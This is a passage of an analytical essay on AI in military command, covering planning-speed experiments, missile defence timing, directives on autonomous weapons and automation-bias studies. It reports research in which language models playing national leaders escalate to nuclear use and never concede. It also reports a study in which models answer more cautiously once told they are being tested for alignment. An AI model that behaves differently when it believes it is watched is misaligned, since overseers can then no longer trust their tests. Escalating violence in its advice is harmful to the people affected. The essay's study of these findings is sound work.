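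Kendall's argument is mostly about accuracy, so it doesn't depend on war becoming too fast for people. He also sets a demanding standard, that the machine be better than people at their best before it takes over. Whether anyone can show this depends a lot on the task. Suppose the Air Force would accept one wrong shot in 1,000. The software would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate was that low. Instructors at a rifle range could run those trials in a few days, and they would know the right answer each time. But nobody can run 3,000 opening battles against China except in simulation, which tests the software only against the enemy that the simulation's programmers imagined.

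### When a faster plan makes a faster strike

In DASH-3, people took about 19 minutes to draft courses of action, and the AI tools took less than one. The effect of that difference on a strike depends on where the aircraft are. The following times are invented except for the 19 minutes and the one minute. The last column adds ten minutes for an officer to check the machine's plan.

| Position of the aircraft | People plan | AI plans | AI plans, officer checks |
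|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours' flight away | 139 minutes | 121 minutes | 131 minutes |
| Ten minutes' flight away | 29 minutes | 11 minutes | 21 minutes |

When the aircraft are two hours away, an AI tool that plans 19 times as fast as humans shortens the whole strike by only 13 percent. A missile launcher that drives off within the hour escapes either way. If the aircraft are ten minutes away and the launcher leaves after 25 minutes, they reach it in time only if the AI tool does the planning. Even with time for an officer to check the plan, they arrive four minutes before the launcher leaves.

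Faster planning may not increase the number of strikes either. A squadron can plan its next attack while its aircraft are still flying the last one, so if planning takes 19 minutes and the round trip takes four hours, the aircraft never wait for a plan.

Munitions supply is another limit. If a force has 600 long-range missiles and can't get more for a year, firing 200 a day instead of 100 empties the stock in three days rather than six. Hitting the same targets sooner can be very valuable, especially if it stops the enemy from firing back. But Lacey himself expects losses so heavy that both sides could run out of drones and missiles before either wins decisively. He notes that Ukraine builds eight million drones a year. At that rate, replacing the three million drones in his opening waves would take about four and a half months. He expects American industry to do much better, but it would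 have to do so before the war or during a pause in it.

Kendall described similar limits on March 6, six days into the Iran campaign, in ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*. He said American forces had moved on from fixed targets to dispersed and hidden ones, against which air power was reaching its limits. He doubted that in the 1991 Gulf War they had destroyed even one mobile Scud launcher before it fired. "A truck's a truck", he said, and its crew can still keep it out of sight until no aircraft are around. Faster decisions by commanders don't help until their forces have found the launcher.

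### Missile defence, where minutes decide

Lacey's argument is much stronger for missile defence. Suppose a missile lands ten minutes after launch. Radar takes two minutes to determine where it is going, and an interceptor takes three to reach it, which leaves five minutes for a decision. Planners who took 19 minutes would finish 11 minutes after the missile landed. Software that took one minute would leave an officer four minutes to check its plan.

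A four-minute warning is enough time to check one missile. If 30 arrive together and each check takes 20 seconds, one officer would need ten minutes, which is too long, but three officers could finish in three minutes and 20 seconds. Extra officers don't help if the warning shrinks to half a minute.

Defence against drones is already close to the point where people are too slow. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy weapons that disable drones. Hiatt says that crews may have only seconds to respond, and he expects people to begin in the loop and end up outside it. His company would benefit from such a change, but his reasoning about time is sound. Mistakes in drone defence also usually do less harm than mistakes in an attack, because a system that fires at a flock of birds only wastes some energy.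 They may do much more harm if the system can also fire at aircraft.

Commanders can still make the decision in advance, even if software has to act in the last few seconds. Kendall expected air defence crews in the Gulf to change their rules as interceptors ran low, firing one at each missile instead of two and ignoring missiles headed for places of little importance. Suppose a battery has 100 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, and 100 missiles are coming. Firing two at each covers only 50 missiles and stops about 48, while firing one at each stops about 80. A commander can do this calculation the day before, choose what to leave undefended, and have software apply the rule during the attack.

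Lacey makes an exception for the decision to start a war, which he wants people to keep because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants military systems to be able to respond without human authorisation if the enemy attacks first, and software can do that only if it can detect that an attack has begun. A false alarm wastes some interceptors if the software only shoots at incoming missiles, but if it also launches the cyberattacks and drone swarms that Lacey describes, the false alarm starts a war that nobody decided to start.

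### Language models in crisis games

Fast decisions can also make a war larger than either side intended. Several researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in a crisis. Their experiments are relevant to whether a model could safely carry out a commander's intent without human supervision, though none of them tested software built to direct a battle.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both players chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

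Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of the games. That is worrying for anyone who wants machines to fight under time pressure, although the deadline was only part of the story given to the models and didn't reduce their computing time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

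The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and territory usually decided the game. Nuclear moves had a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into something more drastic by accident, and such accidents caused two of the three cases of full nuclear war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes both objections. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish every finding. He told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such models already advise human strategists.

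A larger experiment found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, about half of them crises. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers about crises, though some threatened to use them in more than 20 percent. Payne's results differ partly because his games gave models many chances to use nuclear weapons. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use each turn would use nuclear weapons in about 28 percent of games that long. GPT-5.2, which was in both experiments, used them in 64 percent of its games in Payne's experiment, so the rules or the opponent probably made a difference too.

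Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with a few minutes could repeat the question and notice the inconsistency, but nobody would have time to do that in the war Lacey describes. The experiment didn't include people, who may be inconsistent as well. Payne cites an earlier US–China wargame in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts.

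Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that users can reduce escalation fairly easily. They had one small model play eight countries through a 14-day crisis, and scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score was 6.37. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average to 2.76 and ended its occasional nuclear attacks, while making its answers less random cut the average to 3.33. Elbaum and Panter chose a model with little safety training to make the test harder, but they didn't measure whether countries that escalated less still achieved their aims. The results therefore show that needless escalation can be reduced in a game, but not that the software would still help a commander win.

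Tests may also be an unreliable guide to how a model will behave in a war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The reasons behind the answers also seemed to change. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included.

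The scenarios were very simple and described casualties, for example, only as "low" or "high". Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were being deceptive. But the result could make Kendall's condition harder to meet, because an air force that wants to be confident in a machine will have to test it, and the machine may behave differently once it recognises a test. Chupilkin recommends hiding the purpose of some tests and comparing the results.

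### Whether rivals will remove their commanders

Some retired American officers are sure that rivals will let AI decide when to fire. Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace people with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. A country could deploy thousands of such autonomous weapons while its generals still planned every operation. Lt. Gen. David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, made a similar distinction in the same article between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

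Kendall's worry is less specific. He told ChinaTalk that the United States and China are close in a race to automate their forces, and that China may be more willing to make big changes. The speakers on Hiatt's panel also warned of fast and reckless enemy AI, but the two Barrett quotes work for defence companies.

The Chinese armed forces, however, say that their own human commanders should make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from their official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. The number of articles that explicitly gave the human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles with such statements rose from just under 5 percent to about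 6 percent. The usual reasoning is that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war.

Lim counted keywords and phrases, so the figures show how often the paper repeated the position but not how strongly each article argued for it. Because the paper publishes only what the military leadership approves, it is good evidence of official policy but poor evidence of what officers believe or what their software will do. The American promise to keep a human as the final decision-maker has much the same limits as evidence.

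Lim argues that Xi Jinping is putting the policy under strain. In January 2026, China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, its last two top officers with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers whom Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who spent his career enforcing discipline and never commanded troops in the field. Meanwhile, China's armed forces are buying AI for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. Lim cites researchers who studied thousands of procurement requests and concluded that Chinese leaders may want AI to compensate for inexperienced officers whom they don't fully trust.

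Lim thinks this may not work, because the purges could corrupt the data the software needs. An officer who has seen his superiors disappear may report that his unit is ready when it isn't, and a planning tool would then assign it a task it can't perform. Software that relies on radar or sonar is less affected. The newspaper often discusses faulty data, but Lim found no article that connected it to the fear of reporting bad news.

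Lim's evidence shows that Xi removes generals and buys software, but not that he intends the software to command. He might instead use it to direct operations himself, with fewer generals between him and the troops. That would fit his distrust of commanders at least as well, and it would leave a person in charge who might be slower than the officers he removed. According to Jensen and colleagues, China and Russia are also among the seven nuclear-armed states that have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

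The evidence that rivals will automate weapons is therefore stronger than the evidence that they will remove commanders. Still, American planners can't rule out that rivals will remove commanders, and Chinese planners who read essays like Lacey's can't rule out that the United States will. Each side could then remove its own commanders because it expects the other to, even if both would prefer to keep them.

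### An order written before the war

Lacey thinks officers will need to know more about war, not less, because they will have to put everything the machines need into the commander's intent before the fighting starts. He expects this document to run to tens of thousands of pages. It would be the commander's only order to the system, so it would have to include the moral limits that past commanders could leave to their subordinates' judgement. Officers would also need to understand AI well enough to keep it from misinterpreting them. They would have to learn all this beforehand, since the decisive battles would end before anyone gained experience.

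He also accepts that AI may fail in situations outside its training data, and that the country will still need soldiers to hold ground after the first exchange. This makes his looser condition harder to accept. A specialised system trained on American exercises has learned from enemies played by Americans, so a real enemy seems likely to do something the data doesn't include. AGI might cope much better, but it would still depend on what the sensors could detect and how many missiles were left.

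The long order also brings back the problem Lacey wants to avoid. At two minutes a page, a commander would need nearly 17 forty-hour weeks to read 20,000 pages. Lacey expects teams of people and AI to write the order and keep revising it as weapons and enemies change, so parts of it would be out of date before the commander finished reading it. The commander would have to approve most of it from summaries, some of them probably written by AI. That is still better than having seconds to decide, because a staff can argue over the hardest passages for weeks and test them in exercises. But officers would have to choose which pages to read closely, and a mistake on one of the others could go unnoticed until the war began.

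## What human judgement adds to a command decision

Lacey would have commanders make all their judgements before a war and write them down. The officers behind the DASH experiments want a person to keep making decisions during the fighting, but not all of their reasons will last. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude argued that someone had to check whether the plans were viable. But if 97 percent of a tool's plans are viable, a person who checks only for viability will find little to correct, and better software could eventually do the checking too.

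Other arguments for human command would hold even if every AI-generated plan were viable, because a viable plan can serve the wrong purpose, risk too much or be wrong to carry out.

### Three decisions about a drifting ship

One problem in DASH-3 was to protect a disabled Navy ship adrift. Suppose, with invented details, that the ship has 200 sailors aboard and is drifting towards a hostile coast, while the commander's intent is still to keep a port open until a convoy has unloaded. A tool generates a plan to send 12 fighters, a tanker and a jamming aircraft, and the fuel and timing are feasible.

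Those fighters may have been protecting the convoy, in which case the plan could save the ship and lose the port. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) treats this as a normal difficulty in coordinating several efforts at once, since reinforcing one can bring a local success while another runs out of strength. The plan may also require the tanker to fly within range of coastal missiles, even though a tug will reach the ship in two hours. Or it may begin with an attack on a radar beside a clinic. A check of fuel and timing would not catch any of these problems, though a strict scorer might call the tanker's route tactically unsound.

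Dealing with the ship involves generating options, choosing one, and authorising the force it requires. DASH-3 compared people and software only on generating options. Col. John Ohlund told Henley that machines can explore many courses of action of which "only some are executed", so somebody still has to choose. Choosing means weighing the ship against the convoy, and a scorer could not mark the choice right or wrong without first deciding how much each is worth.

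The person who chooses a plan may not be the one who authorises it. A battle manager might prefer a plan that includes a cyberattack, which only a general can order. An armed force could automate one of these decisions and leave the others to people. For example, a ship's air-defence software could fire automatically under a rule the captain set that morning, while officers planned everything else.

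### What an experienced commander notices

The usual argument for having humans decide is that they know things the data leave out. A list of available aircraft may show 12 fighters, but the commander may know that the squadron lost two crews the day before and is in no state to fly.

In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) base their account of command judgement on *coup d'œil*, French for "glance". Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist of war, used the term for a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, including truths that an ordinary mind would miss or find only after long study. This ability is partly a talent, but officers develop it through education, experience and practice in making their own decisions.

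Brittain-Hale and Soldaat don't deny that a machine may give better advice in a particular case, but they worry about what happens to officers who rely on it for years. Such officers may habitually defer to the software and never see the political choices its designers built in. If every headquarters uses similar models, they may all miss the same things. Suppose five headquarters receive the same report on a decoy launcher, and each has a one-in-five chance of being fooled. If they judge independently, all five will be fooled once in 3,125 times. If they all accept the output of one model with the same error rate, all five will be fooled one time in five. The real difference would be smaller, because officers who attended the same schools share blind spots too.

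A two-week sprint can't test a claim about whole careers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) provides some evidence on the narrower claim about context. Along with its fictional officer who has thirty seconds to authorise an attack, the article describes two real US Army exercises from July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

On July 1, officers training to be Army strategists had to propose an American policy for a scenario involving a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from Donovan, an AI model. Afterwards the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had stopped mentioning Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. Taiwan had not appeared in the scenario, the students' papers or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about something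 for which they have no precedent.

The exercise doesn't support a conclusion that broad. The students missed Taiwan as well, and the person who noticed had seen earlier classes do the same exercise, so the episode is better evidence for the value of experience than for the value of human judgement in general. GPT-4o's training very likely connected China with Taiwan, and the model probably missed it because nobody asked what the proposal had left out. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is several generations old. An easy test would be to give current models the same scenario a few dozen times and count how often they mention Taiwan.

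The other exercise, on July 18, was a wargame about the Pacific at the US Army War College. The organisers had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier games. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan. Donovan's plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players took half an hour to realise this, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

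The software in that game failed at feasibility, which the best DASH-3 tool handled well. The players supplied what was missing, but late, because the draft had already shaped their thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore want planners to work on a problem themselves before they consult a model. They call their evidence anecdotal, and neither exercise had a comparison group working without the tool.

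They also cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. If there is no pattern, they argue, software that learns from patterns will be of little use. But then an officer's experience, which *coup d'œil* depends on, would be of little use either, because it helps only if new situations resemble old ones. More plausibly, patterns exist, and an officer picks up some of them from events that nobody writes down.

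The best objection to the argument from context is that people also lose context. The DASH-3 crews forgot parts of a briefing that the best tools retained. And if an officer can explain that the convoy matters more than the ship, someone can type that into the system.

But someone first has to realise that a piece of context matters. The facilitator commented on Taiwan at the end of the exercise, when the finished proposals were available. People often discover what they know by reacting to a plan, which is a good reason to let them question and revise drafts as well as write instructions in advance, but not a reason to always give them the last word. If software eventually has access to everything the commander knows, and uses it better, context will no longer be a reason to favour the commander.

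### Whether killing requires a conscience

One moral argument for human judgement doesn't depend on how good the software is. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." On this view, whoever orders a death should be able to understand what that means and to refuse. Senator Ruben Gallego also worried that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and therefore makes it easier to go to war.

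The obvious reply to the argument that officers have a conscience is Frank Kendall's case for letting the better shooter decide. If officers would wrongly approve 50 of 10,000 proposed attacks and software would wrongly approve 10, leaving the decision to officers would mean 40 more wrongful attacks, and the officers' conscience would be little comfort to the victims.

That is a strong objection to relying on officers alone, but an armed force could require both the officer and the software to approve each attack. There would then be at most the software's 10 wrongful attacks, and fewer if the officers caught any of them. Requiring both approvals would also cause delays and block some lawful attacks that one or the other wrongly rejected. If the target is a launcher about to fire at a city, a delay or a wrong rejection can lead to deaths too.

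The moral argument applies more strongly to some decisions in the case of the drifting ship than to others. It hardly applies to shooting down an incoming missile, which has nobody on board, but it applies fully to attacking the radar beside the clinic. It also applies to the choice of plan, before anyone asks for permission to fire, because that choice determines whether the sailors, the tanker's crew or the patients in the clinic bear the risk.

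An officer needs time and facts to act on conscience. One who has ten seconds and a screen that doesn't show the clinic can't exercise much moral judgement, so putting a person at the end of the process won't satisfy this argument by itself.

### Authority and delegation

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June 5 order on AI in national security, provides a third argument. It attributes public trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process and ends with the people who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president, who can dismiss a general. Because the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, a program can't be part of it.

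The memorandum addresses risks from companies at least as much as risks from machines. It requires agencies to ensure that no vendor can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on. The same principle applies to vendors and programs, since neither has been given the authority to decide how the country uses force.

One objection is that officials delegate all the time. Presidents don't pick every target, and a captain who sets a rule for the ship's air defences has authorised the shots they later fire under it. If an accountable official decides to switch on a machine that chooses plans, the chain of command seems unbroken.

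Landmines show why having a person to hold responsible isn't quite enough. Someone with authority orders soldiers to lay them. But as Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, told Task & Purpose, once a mine is in place it can't tell friend from foe and is difficult to control or recall. An official who delegates a decision should also know roughly what the machine will do and be able to stop it. The air-defence rule meets that condition if the captain can see what the software is shooting at and turn it off. The condition would be much harder to meet with a tool that directs a whole operation. Whether the official would also be legally liable is a separate matter.

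### What officials promise and what Directive 3000.09 covers

American officers mostly describe the human role in general terms. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, for example, promised that a human would make the final decision. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the experiments should help future leaders understand "the moral and ethical lines" and where to impose limits on the human-machine team, but he didn't say what those limits should be.

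Retired Lt. Gen. David Deptula distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The extremes are clear, since software that sorts through drone video supports the kill chain and a weapon that fires at anything that moves controls it. A program that ranks plans and hides the ones it ranks low is harder to classify. Deptula also gave Task & Purpose a more useful test, which is whether commanders and operators "retain appropriate human judgment over the use of force".

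His wording closely follows Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012. The current public text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" leaves the amount open, but other requirements are more specific:

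- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Its controls must be readily understandable to trained operators.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before anyone fields them.

Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships from sudden attacks by firing at objects such as incoming missiles don't need senior approval. The ship's air defences would probably be exempt.

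A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported.

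The directive's text may soon change. The White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to be public as of early December, although the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

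The 2023 directive doesn't cover decision-support tools like those in DASH, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Horowitz also said that it doesn't cover science and technology work, which may also exclude experiments like DASH. Senator Gallego (2026) seems to have noticed the gap. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons and by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations.

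To close part of the gap, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should treat the software commanding a group of drones as an autonomous weapon, because that software makes the lethal decision. Its definition would include any agent that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". That would cover Lacey's swarm commander but not a tool that offers a general three plans, because the general intervenes by choosing one.

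The Senate's version of the annual defence bill goes further. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would apply the directive's standard to planning itself, though the bill doesn't explain what the judgement must involve. The bill hadn't reached the full Senate when NOTUS described it in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval in July.

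For now, planning tools come under broader principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Under these principles, personnel should exercise appropriate judgement and care with AI, understand the technology well enough for their jobs, and remain responsible for its use. A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon doesn't always follow such guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

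### A final decision among three plans

The ship example is a fair test of Finney's promise. Suppose a tool drafts four plans, ranks them by their chance of saving the ship and shows the commander the top three. The figures are invented.

| Plan | Chance of saving the ship | Chance that the whole crew survives | Fighters taken from the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fighters to the north | 92 percent | 90 percent | 12 |
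| B: fighters to the south | 91 percent | 90 percent | 12 |
| C: fewer fighters, more jamming | 89 percent | 88 percent | 10 |
| D: take the crew off by helicopter | 40 percent | 97 percent | 2 |

The commander studies A, B and C, thinks about the convoy and picks C because it needs fewer fighters. Nobody overruled the commander, so in the literal sense a human made the final decision. But a commander who cared more about the sailors and the convoy than about the ship would have preferred D, which never appeared on the screen.

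This case satisfies none of the three arguments for human judgement. The commander knew that the convoy mattered most but could use that knowledge only to save two fighters. The commander had no chance to weigh the ship against the crew as a matter of conscience. And whoever wrote the ranking rule had more influence on the result than the commander did. If a programmer at a software company wrote it, someone outside the chain of command made an important decision about the use of force. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn about this kind of hidden political choice.

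A commander who had set the rule, by telling the staff to save the ship above all, would at least have made the choice that eliminated D, perhaps without foreseeing that result. The screen would look the same whoever had set the rule, so an observer who saw only the final click couldn't tell how much the commander had decided.

Showing every plan would take too much of the commander's time. Two of the DASH-2 tools produced about 300 options per problem, which would take two and a half hours to read at 30 seconds each. A better display would show plans that differ in kind, since the top three by a single measure may be small variations on one idea, as A and B are. It could also let the commander change the measure; ranking by the crew's survival, for example, would put D first.

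Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Annett wants commanders to act at machine speed and thinks power increasingly comes from structuring choices, so people should influence how a decision takes shape, how the software evaluates it and how forces carry it out, instead of concentrating their authority at one point. For the ship, that would mean setting the ranking rule and risk limits before the plans appear, then being free to reject every plan.

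An exercise could measure how much this helps. The organisers would ask each commander beforehand how much the ship, its crew and the convoy matter, then have the tool leave the plan that best fits the answer out of its top three. Half the commanders would see only those three plans, and half could also change the ranking and look through the rejected plans. The organisers would then compare how many in each group found the missing plan, or asked whether there was one, to judge how much of the final decision each display left to the commander.

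## Automation bias and the checking of machine-made plans

A commander who can look through the plans a tool rejected still has to tell good plans from bad ones, and so do the staff who check the plans first. They may trust the software too much or too little, and either mistake can lead to deaths.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by sending a heat-seeking weapon against a launcher under trees on a cloudy day because the software ranked that weapon first. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the software didn't flag. In 2016, a Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was watching a film,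 died in the collision. A planner who sees no warning on the screen could make the same kind of mistake by leaving a tanker's route unchecked.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that people may defer to a machine to save effort, or because sharing a decision with it makes them feel less guilty if things go wrong. According to an article for the Modern War Institute, software can also seem authoritative because it presents statistical guesses with great confidence and precision.

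The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is more reliable than the person's own judgement. The same officer can make both errors in one afternoon, for example by accepting a machine's bad choice of weapon and then rejecting a good route it suggests.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, people had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. A supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and people could change their own. People with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice most, changing their answers after receiving it 25 percent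 of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those who knew least about AI and 16 percent for those who knew most. Some of the advice was right, so these figures include justified reliance.

The same task gave clearer results about errors when 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did it in 2025. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it, and the public did so in 9.0 percent, including rounds in which the AI was right in the total. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

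Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice far more often, in about 44 to 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably much too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, close to the reported total of 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

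The cadets may have resisted wrong advice because of their training, but they were also better at the task, scoring 77 percent in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52 percent. The model controls for that difference, but not for every other difference between cadets and civilians. Both groups also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. A battle manager who receives a finished plan from a tool hasn't committed to an answer first, and may be easier to mislead.

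In Australia, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some of the films had labels imitating those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly, though the sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and the cadets could usually see whether the stranger was holding a rifle or a camera. A planner reading a course of action can't spot a missing tanker or an unsuitable sensor so easily.

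*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments on Israeli military personnel using a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. The experiments had 2,015 participants, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference.

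Shereshevsky (2026) says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the experiment found no evidence of automation bias but is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that comparing trust in a machine with trust in an intelligence officer doesn't show how many bad targets the participants would have caught, because people can trust the machine less and still trust both too much.

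These results are hard to reconcile with Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's claim that people in high-stakes settings accept 60 to 80 percent of automated recommendations even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. Neither the cadets nor the public came close to that rate. But identifying an aircraft has one right answer and takes a few seconds. None of these experiments asked experienced officers to review a whole plan, and none measured errors of omission.

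### Patriot and Aegis

An armed force can also train its people to trust a machine too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot missile-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can track and identify aircraft and missiles, and can fire with or without a person's approval.

The Army preferred to run Patriot in its automatic mode because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. It trained those crews with rote drills. Patriot had been successful in the 1991 Gulf War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system had misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that required a person to confirm the attack, and the person did. A Pentagon advisory board later blamed several failures, including the system's displays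 and software and the way the Army operated it.

The Navy put more emphasis on human decisions. Several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might be faulty. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

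The *Vincennes* is a common example of people wrongly rejecting a machine's output, and the West Point study describes it that way. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew didn't seem to recognise the information the system displayed. A crew needs a clearer display if it misreads the screen under stress, but a better idea of how reliable the system is if it reads the screen correctly and doesn't believe it.

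A few accidents can't show which service had the safer policy, because nobody has counted how often each kind of crew was right. The Patriot cases do show that requiring a person's approval isn't enough to stop a bad shot. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney promised that a human would make the final decision in the DASH programme, but a crew member who confirmed an attack on a friendly aircraft also made the final decision.

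### The dispute over Lavender

Critics of AI targeting often cite Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that it marked people as suspected militants for assassination. An unnamed source said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). They reportedly did so knowing the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Previously, such attacks had required a thorough assessment showing that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024).

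An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could approve 180 in an hour. If 10 percent were wrong, 18 of those people would be listed by mistake, and checking only whether the target was male would catch very few of the errors.

The IDF, the Israeli military, disputes this account. It says Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the IDF doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes another part of the IDF's reply, in which it rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

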